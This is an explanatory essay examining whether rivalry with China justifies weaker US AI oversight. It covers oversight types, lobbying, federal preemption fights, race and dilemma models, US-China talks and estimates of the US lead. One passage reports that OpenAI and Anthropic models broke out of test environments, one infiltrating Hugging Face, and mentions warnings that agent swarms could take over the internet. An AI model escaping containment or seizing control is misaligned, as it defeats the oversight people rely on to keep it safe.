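# Does rivalry with China and North Korea justify less AI oversight? The argument and the evidence on Chinese innovation

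## The argument that rivals leave no room for oversight

The United States and China build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and American politicians and technology companies often describe the two countries as competitors in a race. Many of them conclude that the United States must not burden its own developers with safety rules, because China will press on regardless. This argument from rivalry has guided federal policy since January 2025, when President Donald Trump returned to office and rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI, which had imposed basic safety reporting on companies. Six months later the White House published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race". Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn't Real* describes the idea of a race against China as central to this deregulation.

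In this debate, oversight means any outside check on the companies that develop AI, from requiring them to publish safety plans to ordering them to stop work. Most of the dispute concerns frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time.

### Four premises

Someone can believe that AI is very dangerous and still make this argument. On this view, if American companies slow down, a Chinese company can still build the same dangerous system some months later, under a government over which Americans have no say. If such systems begin to speed up research on their own successors, a lead of a few months could grow until nobody can close it, and whoever held it would decide which safeguards everyone else lives with. A safety rule that delays American developers could therefore make the world less safe even if it works as intended. Vice President JD Vance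 has warned that a country that paused for safety might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI under the control of the People's Republic of China.

For that reasoning to go through, four things have to be true:

1. A rival is close enough to overtake the United States, and independent enough to do so without American work to build on.
2. Being first brings a lasting advantage.
3. Oversight slows American developers enough to matter.
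4. Speed adds more to security than oversight does.

The conclusion fails if any one of these premises is false. If China is far behind, American developers have months to spare for tests and audits. If China is close only because its companies reproduce American results, slowing the leader may slow the follower as well. If a lead disappears within a year, being second for a while is unpleasant but not disastrous. If oversight takes a developer almost no time, the country doesn't have to choose between oversight and speed. And if hasty development creates more danger than a lead removes, rushing makes the country less secure.

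Someone who gives each of the four premises an 80% chance, and treats them as independent, should give all four together only about a 41% chance (0.8 to the fourth power). But the premises are not really independent. If China can close the gap within months, that is evidence that leads don't last, which makes a lasting advantage less likely. A defender can answer that leads will stop being short once AI automates AI research. That may be right, but nobody has yet crossed that threshold, and much of the argument depends on this prediction. A defender can also reply, correctly, that a 41% chance of permanent subordination is enough to act on. But so is a modest chance of an AI catastrophe, so the dispute still depends on comparing speed with oversight.

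In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) divides the argument into three premises instead of four and thinks all three are false. He calls the doctrine the "Regulation Sacrifice" and summarizes it as the belief that "every month of additional speed is worth more to national security" than any reduction in risk from near-term oversight, so states should put off regulation until their lead is unassailable. His "durable lead" premise corresponds to the lasting advantage above, and his "net security benefit" premise to the claim that speed adds more security than oversight. The third premise, confusingly named "low drag," is that governance slows developers so much that removing it would speed them up noticeably.

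Abiri's summary is stronger than it needs to be. A defender can believe that some months of speed are worth more than some safety rules without believing it of every month and every rule, and the weaker belief is harder to refute. Abiri also has no separate premise about the rival. He cites China's rapid progress as evidence that American leads do not last, and attributes it to several causes, including falling computing costs, more efficient methods at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, openly released and leaked models, and researchers who change jobs. His point holds whether the progress comes from invention or borrowing, since either shortens a lead. But the difference matters a great deal for who can overtake. A rival that can invent its way to the front may have test scores similar to those of one that can copy its way to just behind it, but only the rival that can invent can overtake.

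### What "less oversight" would mean

How much time oversight costs depends on which oversight a speaker has in mind.

Disclosure is the lightest kind of oversight. A developer publishes its safety plan, or the risks it looked for and what it found. Requiring less disclosure leaves the public knowing less and mainly saves the developer the work of writing things up. Incident reporting is slightly heavier, because the company has to tell officials about its failures. Utah's HB 286, a 2026 bill, would have set a 15-day deadline, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Without a duty to report, officials learn of an accident later, or from the victim. Companies report incidents after they happen, so the duty need not delay a release.

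Testing can delay a model's release if experts must examine the model before the public gets it. Less testing might mean running fewer tests, or letting companies decide whether to run the same ones. In early August 2026, the federal government introduced a voluntary security review for advanced models, but its parameters were still unclear in mid-September, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*.

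Auditors examine the company as well as the model. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a House discussion draft of June 2026 that would have required large developers to hire licensed independent auditors every six months and give them access to records, staff and systems. Violations would have carried penalties of up to $1 million each per day. Less oversight of this kind could mean yearly audits, narrower access, or letting companies audit themselves.

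Under licensing, a developer may not release a model until the government agrees. A power to block releases is milder, because the developer may go ahead unless the government objects. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), an otherwise partisan piece, relays Reuters reporting that Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a blocking power before the November 2026 election, with a right for companies to challenge it in federal court. Less licensing could mean giving officials a shorter deadline, covering fewer models, or replacing licences with a blocking power.

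The strictest kind of oversight is a mandatory pause in development. Senator Bernie Sanders wants one for advanced systems, along with a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A one-month pause delays development by one month.

The argument from rivalry is strongest against a pause and weakest against disclosure and incident reporting, which can run alongside development. A defender may answer that light rules grow into heavy ones. David Sacks, who was Trump's AI and crypto czar until March 2026, predicted after the election that Democrats would create a federal department to review and approve every frontier model. But he feared that such a department would lead to censorship, an objection that doesn't depend on rivalry with China.

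### Who makes the argument

The people who make the argument seldom say which kind of oversight they mean. When Cruz announced a Senate hearing in May 2025, he said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Sixteen months later he was negotiating the power to block releases. Sacks defended the repeal of the Biden order in January 2025 by saying the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". In June 2026 he warned that overregulation could end the country's lead, which he put at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*).

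Companies used much of the same language in March 2025, when the White House asked for comments on its planned Action Plan. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, wrote of "a Chinese Communist Party (CCP) determined to overtake us by 2030", warned that state AI laws could undermine national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google wrote that AI policymaking had "paid disproportionate attention to the risks" and asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, also wrote of American dominance but wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful model quickly. Abiri quotes all three submissions. People can believe in the race without wanting less oversight. The Democratic Senate leader Chuck Schumer has warned that falling behind China on AI would mean falling behind "everywhere", and in September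 2026 he demanded that Congress act on AI safety if Trump would not.

Trump, Sacks, Cruz and House Speaker Mike Johnson name China as the rival. Vance has spoken more broadly of "hostile foreign adversaries", and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman of "our adversaries". No American official appears to have named North Korea as the country that would overtake the United States if Washington regulated AI. North Korea comes up in the wider debate as a user of American products. The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026) cites Google's finding that actors linked to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran had tried to use its Gemini model for hacking and other operations.

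The argument met unusual opposition from AI executives in September 2026. OpenAI had disclosed that its models broke out of a test environment and infiltrated Hugging Face, a site where developers share code, and Anthropic had reported a similar episode. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. In 2023 he had told the Senate that pausing American development would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". His essay warned that within six to twelve months AI could coordinate swarms of agents able to take over the internet, and it asked for outside scrutiny, common standards among democracies and negotiations with "authoritarian powers" such as China. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him.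 The newspaper's *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China* reports that Amodei called regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective way to slow down, because it would bind unwilling companies too.

Trump dismissed the warnings as "a hoax". He said "Whoever wins AI, wins" and that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Johnson told CNN that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China".

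In a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces, Sacks wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the frontier, so they could go ahead and slow down whenever they liked, without a cartel or an approval process. He added that China was "very unlikely to join a global agreement". This is hard to square with the argument from rivalry, because a voluntary pause would use up as much of the lead over China as a mandatory pause of the same length, and Sacks had said in June that the whole lead was only six to nine months. Perhaps he trusts companies to judge a pause better than officials would, or to end it sooner. That is a respectable view about regulators, but it could be just as true if China had no AI industry.

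Later in September Trump signed an accord with Altman, Amodei, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord allowed for future regulation but relied mainly on voluntary measures, such as internal and external auditors to assess safety. So the White House does not believe that every check on AI helps China. It had already imposed a heavy check in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two frontier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. A defender of the argument could fairly say that this order restricted the models' use but not their development. That defense fits the accord less well, because a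 serious audit takes up a developer's time whether or not a law requires it.

### The charge that it is a lobbying line

Critics say, more simply, that the argument is popular because it benefits the people who make it. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, made this charge early. Its *US-China AI Race* (2023) described industry and national security figures using the race to resist regulation of American technology companies, including antitrust and privacy law. Its later *AI Arms Race 2.0* lists the measures the argument was used against: a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and a broad AI accountability bill.

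Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* examines the financial interests behind the argument more closely. In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Zuckerberg warned senators that restrictions on innovation such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website with funding from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz urged Californians to oppose SB 1047, a bill to require safety testing before release, because it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's 2025 submission mentions China more than 30 times and invokes it in every policy proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data. Since the same argument is used against privacy law, antitrust law and safety tests, it probably doesn't depend much on the details of any of them.

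The lobbying account does not show that the argument about China is false, because a company can profit from a true statement. Transformer itself grants that some advocates are sincere. The industry's interests also conflict. The AI Now Institute acknowledges that the same rivalry produced export controls on advanced chips, which closed off a large market to American hardware companies and left Nvidia and Oracle deeply unhappy. The lobbying account fits the events of September 2026 least well, since the heads of leading AI companies were then calling for a slowdown while politicians told them that China made it impossible. Sacks attributes such calls to "regulatory capture", in which established companies seek rules that will hold back newer rivals. Since self-interest is used to explain both the companies' resistance to regulation and their support for it, we cannot use it to determine whether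 China is close or whether an audit would cause a month's delay.

### One national rule or fifty

Much of the debate in Washington has been about a different claim, that one national rule is better than fifty state rules. Its supporters want preemption, federal law that overrides state law. Nathan Leamer, who runs an advocacy group with ties to a pro-AI political fund, combined the two claims in December 2025. He argued in Semafor's *Debatable* that some 1,200 state proposals and laws would leave startups facing "50 different interpretations of AI governance" and would hand leadership to China. But his complaint about compliance is about the number of rules, and a single strict federal rule would resolve it. A speaker who wants only uniformity would accept a national rule as demanding as the strictest state's, so one who would reject it wants less oversight.

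The first big attempt to preempt state AI laws came in May 2025, when the House passed a bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Supporters warned that without the moratorium the United States would lose the race to China. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts that the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it from the bill. In November Trump asked Republicans to put a ban on state rules into the annual defence bill, but that attempt also failed. The consumer group Public Citizen had objected that the ban would strip states of authority "without putting any federal guardrails in place", according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025).

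Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for certain federal broadband funds. In February 2026 the White House wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a Republican's bill that relied largely on disclosure and incident reports, and the bill died. The White House may have objected to state rules in particular or to AI rules in general. The framework it sent to Congress on March 20 did not settle the question. It called for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which would be both uniform and light, and urged Congress to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property and prevent censorship.

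Proposals in Congress have since shown that lawmakers can accept one of the two claims without the other. The June 2026 discussion draft, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would have frozen state laws on how companies build AI models for three years while adding the compulsory audits described above. That would have meant fewer sets of rules but more federal oversight. On July 23 the two introduced the draft's safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers of frontier models to publish information about them, write plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The act would bar states from imposing their own new obligations on developers for risk transparency, auditing or incident reporting.

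In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a Senate majority of 56 to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On November 19, Trahan released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", which would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. That would raise the minimum standard nationwide, but companies could still face different rules in each of the fifty states. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Trump will still be able to veto bills when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, and as of December 4 lawmakers had not agreed on whether federal restrictions should override state ones.

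## Whether the competition is a race, and what racing does to safety

People use the word "race" for three different situations. In a contest with a finish line, like the race to the Moon, one side wins and it ends. In an arms race, two militaries keep building because each fears falling behind, and they can go on for decades without a winner. In economic competition, countries and companies try to outsell each other, and one that slips to second place can still do well. How much a delay matters depends on which situation the United States is in. A month's delay can lose a contest with a finish line, but in open-ended competition the country loses roughly a month's worth of advantage, which its government can weigh against whatever it gained in that month.

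The White House's Action Plan compares AI to the space race, implying that the competition has a finish line. In their Lawfare essay *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson reply that AI has no equivalent of landing on the Moon. A country whose models lead this month has to keep working to lead next month. In their view, the only way to win for good would be to use a temporary lead to disable the rival permanently, by conquering it, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. They add that politicians who want this should tell the public. Their argument is convincing for today's AI, but they assume that no future system will make disabling a rival easy.

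The military competition looks more like a real race. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has ordered the armed forces to build AI into various systems because "speed wins". He has also said that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite pursue the goals people intended. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army has sought to use AI to act faster than its adversaries. But a new weapon has usually given its inventor only a temporary advantage. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge exceptions, such as stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where leads have lasted for decades. Those leads depend on factories, capital and manufacturing skill, whereas knowledge about AI spreads much more easily.

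An arms race is also a strange reason for less oversight, since much of the danger comes from the racing. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two countries could go to war, each believing it had the stronger forces. They also worry that a state losing ground might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system, which automated part of the launch decision, is a precedent.

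In economic competition, an early lead lasts longest when a product has network effects, meaning it becomes more useful as more people use it. A social network, for example, is hard to leave when all your friends are on it. Arbel and Tokson find few such effects in AI. Users can switch from one model to another, and many of them care more about price, speed or reliability than about having the smartest model. Arbel and Tokson concede that there are strong arguments on both sides about whether some developer will find a lasting advantage. The Action Plan relies on a somewhat different claim, that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards. That could happen if programmers everywhere built their products around one country's chips and software, but a safety audit of an American model wouldn't stop anyone from buying American chips.

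Most of the competition with China is open-ended, and part of it is an arms race. The competition has an end point only if some future AI gives its owner a decisive advantage.

### How a lead of months could become decisive

Defenders of the race have a good reason to expect such an AI. AI systems already help engineers write the software for new AI systems, and as they improve, each generation will help more with building the next. Researchers call the possible result an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts in which more than half of the participants thought it at least as likely as not that, within five years of AI outperforming humans on most tasks, technology would advance more than ten times as fast.

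Suppose an American developer is six months ahead of a Chinese one when its systems take over AI research, and that its progress then becomes ten times as fast. By the time the Chinese developer reaches the same point, the American developer has made five years of progress at the old rate, whereas a six-month lead used to mean slightly better test scores.

But the Chinese developer then speeds up too. If its progress follows the same path, it remains six months behind. Self-improvement still gives the leader a few months in which its AI is enormously better, and the leader would have to use those months to prevent the rival from catching up.

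A lot would have to be true for this to work. AI would have to do almost all of the research. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research could go at most ten times faster, even if AI did the rest instantly. Each improvement in AI would have to speed up research by more than the growing difficulty of the remaining problems slowed it down. The rival would have to fail to steal or copy the results in time. The leader would have to keep control of its AI, and that AI would have to be useful against a country with nuclear weapons.

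Arbel and Tokson doubt that the returns will be large enough, because diminishing returns are normal in technology. They point to scaling laws, the measured relationships between a model's performance and the resources used to train it. Performance tends to rise with the logarithm of those resources, so if one improvement takes ten times the original compute (computing power), a second improvement of the same size takes a hundred times the original. This objection is serious, but it doesn't settle the matter, because scaling laws describe what happens when developers use more compute with much the same methods, and an AI researcher might find better ones.

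Even a brilliant AI researcher needs chips to run experiments and electricity to run the chips. Arbel and Tokson expect hardware, industrial capacity and power to be the ultimate bottlenecks, and they think China may have an advantage in some of them. China leads in making solar panels, for example. But the United States has the advantage in chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If both countries automate AI research, the one with more compute can run more experiments. Hardware shortages could therefore slow an intelligence explosion without ending the American lead.

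It is also unclear whether a much better AI could overcome a nuclear deterrent. Some analysts fear that it could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers or build a missile shield that nothing gets through. The political scientist James Fearon argues that such efforts could be defeated by countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall and colleagues add that a state might attack before its rival's advantage became decisive. They find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research, but they think war would be more likely if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way. They note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

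A decisive lead is therefore possible but unproven, and it depends on several uncertain things going right for the leader. The possibility also counts against reducing oversight, because if a few months of self-improvement could decide the world's future, an undetected fault in the leading AI would do the most harm during those months.

### Whether China is trying to reach superintelligence first

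Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They see less secrecy and fewer controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race, and Beijing doesn't obviously talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach it before the United States. They quote a 2026 chapter, "The Most Dangerous Fiction", in which the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further. He concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

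American institutions have been more open about racing. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans).

China's behavior in the chip market also fits a slower and broader competition. The Straits Times reports Bessent as saying that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they could buy under licence, because they were trying to build their own. A government trying to win quickly would presumably want every good chip it could get, while one planning for decades might accept worse chips to build up a domestic industry. But this is one American official's account, and Chinese buyers may simply not trust Washington to keep granting licences.

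There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on this reading. A government with a secret program would keep quiet about it, and a government that is behind has little reason to announce a race it might lose. The public silence also isn't complete. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report headlined "China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence". They also take Washington's repeated loosening of chip controls as a sign that the United States has not consistently raced either, but the Commerce Department tightened those controls again on November 16, 2026, a few weeks after they wrote.

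Nobody has shown that the Chinese state has a program to reach superintelligence first, but that doesn't tell us what Beijing would do if it saw a chance to take the lead. The argument from rivalry also doesn't require a hostile plan, because a Chinese company could overtake American ones for purely commercial reasons. But if Beijing isn't racing now, what the United States does next may influence whether it starts.

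### Two dilemmas

People who say the United States can't risk slowing down often have a prisoner's dilemma in mind, whether or not they call it that. Each country can be careful or hurry. In the table below, higher numbers are better, and America's result comes first.

| | China is careful | China hurries |
|---|---|---|
| America is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| America hurries | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China is careful, America gets 4 by hurrying and 3 by being careful. If China hurries, America gets 2 by hurrying and 1 by being careful. So each country should hurry whatever the other does, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. A defender of speed can agree that this is a sad result and still say that one country can't improve it by being careful alone. David Sacks's prediction that China wouldn't join a global agreement is consistent with that argument.

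The conclusion depends on the numbers, though. If both countries are likely to lose control of their AI when both hurry, each might get 0 instead of 2. America would then do better to be careful even if China hurried, because second place (1) beats a shared disaster (0). But Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

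In a security dilemma, one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, which responds in kind. Fear alone could therefore make two countries race even if neither wants supremacy. Suppose that hurrying while the other country is careful is worth only 2.5, because hurrying is dangerous and costly, and that the other numbers in the table stay the same. Each country then prefers to do what the other does. With these numbers, America should be careful only if it is more than two-thirds sure that China will be careful too.

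Convincing a rival that you mean well might be enough to stop it hurrying in a security dilemma, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where it would hurry anyway. Arbel and Tokson believe that talk of a race can create one, because each country's investment looks like aggression to the other, whose response then seems to confirm that the race was real. The chip dispute went somewhat like this. After Washington tightened its controls in November 2026, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. But a country planning to dominate would also complain about chip controls, so states find it hard to tell which dilemma they are in.

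Either way, hurrying tends to make AI less safe. Rendall and colleagues reason that it is quicker and easier to build very capable AI without regard for safety. A race therefore takes time, people and money away from alignment research. It also encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the two countries to work together. Even if most developers are careful, the least careful one may decide the outcome. Arbel and Tokson add that commanders in a race will feel pressure to hand decisions to AI because it is faster than they are. Russia and Ukraine already use drones that can find and destroy targets without explicit human permission.

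These arguments are plausible, but nobody has measured how much of the haste comes from rivalry with China. American developers would hurry to beat one another even if China had no AI industry. Arbel and Tokson think that ordinary commercial pressure would still leave developers time to test their systems, if only to avoid liability, and that the race gives companies a convenient excuse to skip that testing.

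### How much caution a lead allows

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the pressure to skimp on safety. In the simplest case, two teams know each other's capability, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the model subtracts it from the team's capability, and the team with the higher result builds powerful AI first. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster.

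Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a safe victory by the other team at 1 minus *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with enmity 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with enmity 1 considers the rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Call the leader's advantage in capability *L* and its safety level *s*. The follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *L*. Overtaking is therefore worth just under *s* − *L* to the follower, since that is the chance that its own AI turns out safe. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*), the chance that the leader's AI is safe multiplied by what the leader's victory is worth to the follower. The follower has no reason to overtake as long as

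*s* − *L* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *L*/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, capped at 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The leader can't go higher without risking a loss. If it chose 0.8 in the second case, the follower could win with a safety level of nearly 0.5, which is better for the follower than the 0.4 it would get by staying behind.

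This is the most caution the leader can take without losing its lead. If the follower cut its safety to zero, the leader in the second case would have to lower its safety from 0.6 to 0.3 to stay ahead.

A larger lead leaves more room for caution, which supports keeping one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it to get safety right. But halving the enmity does exactly as much for safety as doubling the lead, so a policy that lengthens the lead while making the rival more hostile could bring no benefit. A lead also helps only if the leader is willing to use it for safety. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would make safety an important goal, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern about it.

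In the same model, a law that binds the leader but not the follower can raise or lower the chance of disaster, depending on how much safety it requires. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1 again, a law that requires a safety level of 0.3 or less changes nothing, because the leader would choose 0.3 anyway. If the law requires 0.5 and the leader just meets it, the follower overtakes with a safety level of nearly 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 70% to about 80%. If the law requires full safety, the follower can overtake with a level of nearly 0.7, and the chance of disaster falls to about 30%.

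Defenders of speed are therefore right that regulating only one side can backfire when the follower is close and hostile. In this example, a strict rule would still make the world much safer than no rule, but the rival would win. Anyone who rejects the strict rule for that reason has to believe that the rival's victory would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe.

In the model, the teams' capabilities never change, so the leader can't use its time to pull ahead and the follower can't learn from the leader's work. There is only one prize and one winner, so the model is a poor guide to the parts of the competition that have no finish line. Every bit of safety slows a team down by the same amount, although publishing a safety plan may take almost no time. The model also leaves out the fact that real governments misjudge how far ahead they are, and it doesn't allow the two teams to make a deal.

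### Agreement as a way out

If the two teams agreed to full safety, the leader would win and have no reason to cheat. But with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the follower would get 0.5 by keeping its promise and nearly 0.7 by secretly breaking it. The agreement would hold only if each side could monitor the other. Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would accept that much monitoring, and they expect better methods to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware.

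Sharing safety research requires much less trust. No country gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share its findings on how to prevent this. Rendall and colleagues compare this with the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

In September 2026 the United States and China began to talk about AI risks. China's commerce ministry said the two sides held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in the United States, Chinese state media reported (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Trump and China's leader Xi Jinping then agreed at the White House to a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, and to what Washington calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean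 AI in general. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and hoped to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). This could ease a security dilemma by giving each side a better idea of what the other is doing, but it would do little in a prisoner's dilemma, because neither country has promised any restraint. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November,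 but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned only preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, compares the agreement with the one President Joe Biden and Xi made in November 2024 that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding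 would cover many more operations, but the public knows its terms only from Bessent.

It is not clear whether the exchange due by November took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, said it was confirmed for November 27, and on November 24 Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as scheduled for that month. In the Caixin article, Gilad Abiri, the critic of the "Regulation Sacrifice", proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. If both countries required the same tests, neither would lose ground to the other by testing.

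## How far ahead the United States is

The size of the American lead varies across parts of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* divides AI into three layers, which are compute, models and applications. Companies use compute to train models, which they or their customers then use in applications, from internet search to factory robots and weapons. The United States has far more compute than China, and its best models are some months ahead, but China may lead in several applications. People who say that China is catching up could mean any of the three layers.

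### Models

Estimates of the U.S. lead in AI models range from two to nine months, though some aren't given in months. Sacks's figure, which Moriarty reported, is near the top of the range. The lowest is from *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay by Alvin Graylin for the Asia Society, a think tank where he is a fellow.

The British and American governments run their own tests of Chinese models. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes July 2026 results from Britain's AI Security Institute. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April (CAISI, 2026), and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June. The research group Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks (standard tests) into one Capabilities Index.

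Two more estimates are percentages. One is in Stanford University's AI Index 2026, and an unofficial website, *US vs China*, traces it to Arena, where people vote on models' answers. The other comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, as reported in The Business Times article *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026).

| Estimate | Date | What it compares | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
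| Sacks, in Moriarty | June 2026 | The two countries' AI | 6–9 months |
| Graylin | Spring 2026 | Best American and Chinese models | 2–3 months |
| Stanford, in *US vs China* | March 2026 | Ratings on Arena | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in The Business Times | October 2026 | Scores on the LiveBench benchmark | 3% |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best closed and open-weight models, from any country | 4 months, or 8 index points |
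| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | Best American and Chinese models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| UK AI Security Institute, in Clark | July 2026 | Two Chinese models, on hacking only | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, in five fields | 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |

Some of these figures differ because they compare different things. Epoch's figure for the lag of Chinese models is seven months. Its four-month figure is for the lag of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, behind closed ones, which stay on their developers' servers. The two are easy to confuse because Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models, but some open-weight models are American and some Chinese models are closed.

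The British figure covers only hacking, which GLM-5.2 is unusually good at. Even in hacking, the lag grew when the institute set a longer task. In a simulated network attack called The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as an American model released almost seven months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than one released seven months before it. The Chinese startup Moonshot AI announced another model, Kimi K3, in July. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into attacks, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none. CAISI cautioned that its estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability was less certain than its estimates for other models because it came from this one benchmark.

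### How a gap of months can look like 3%

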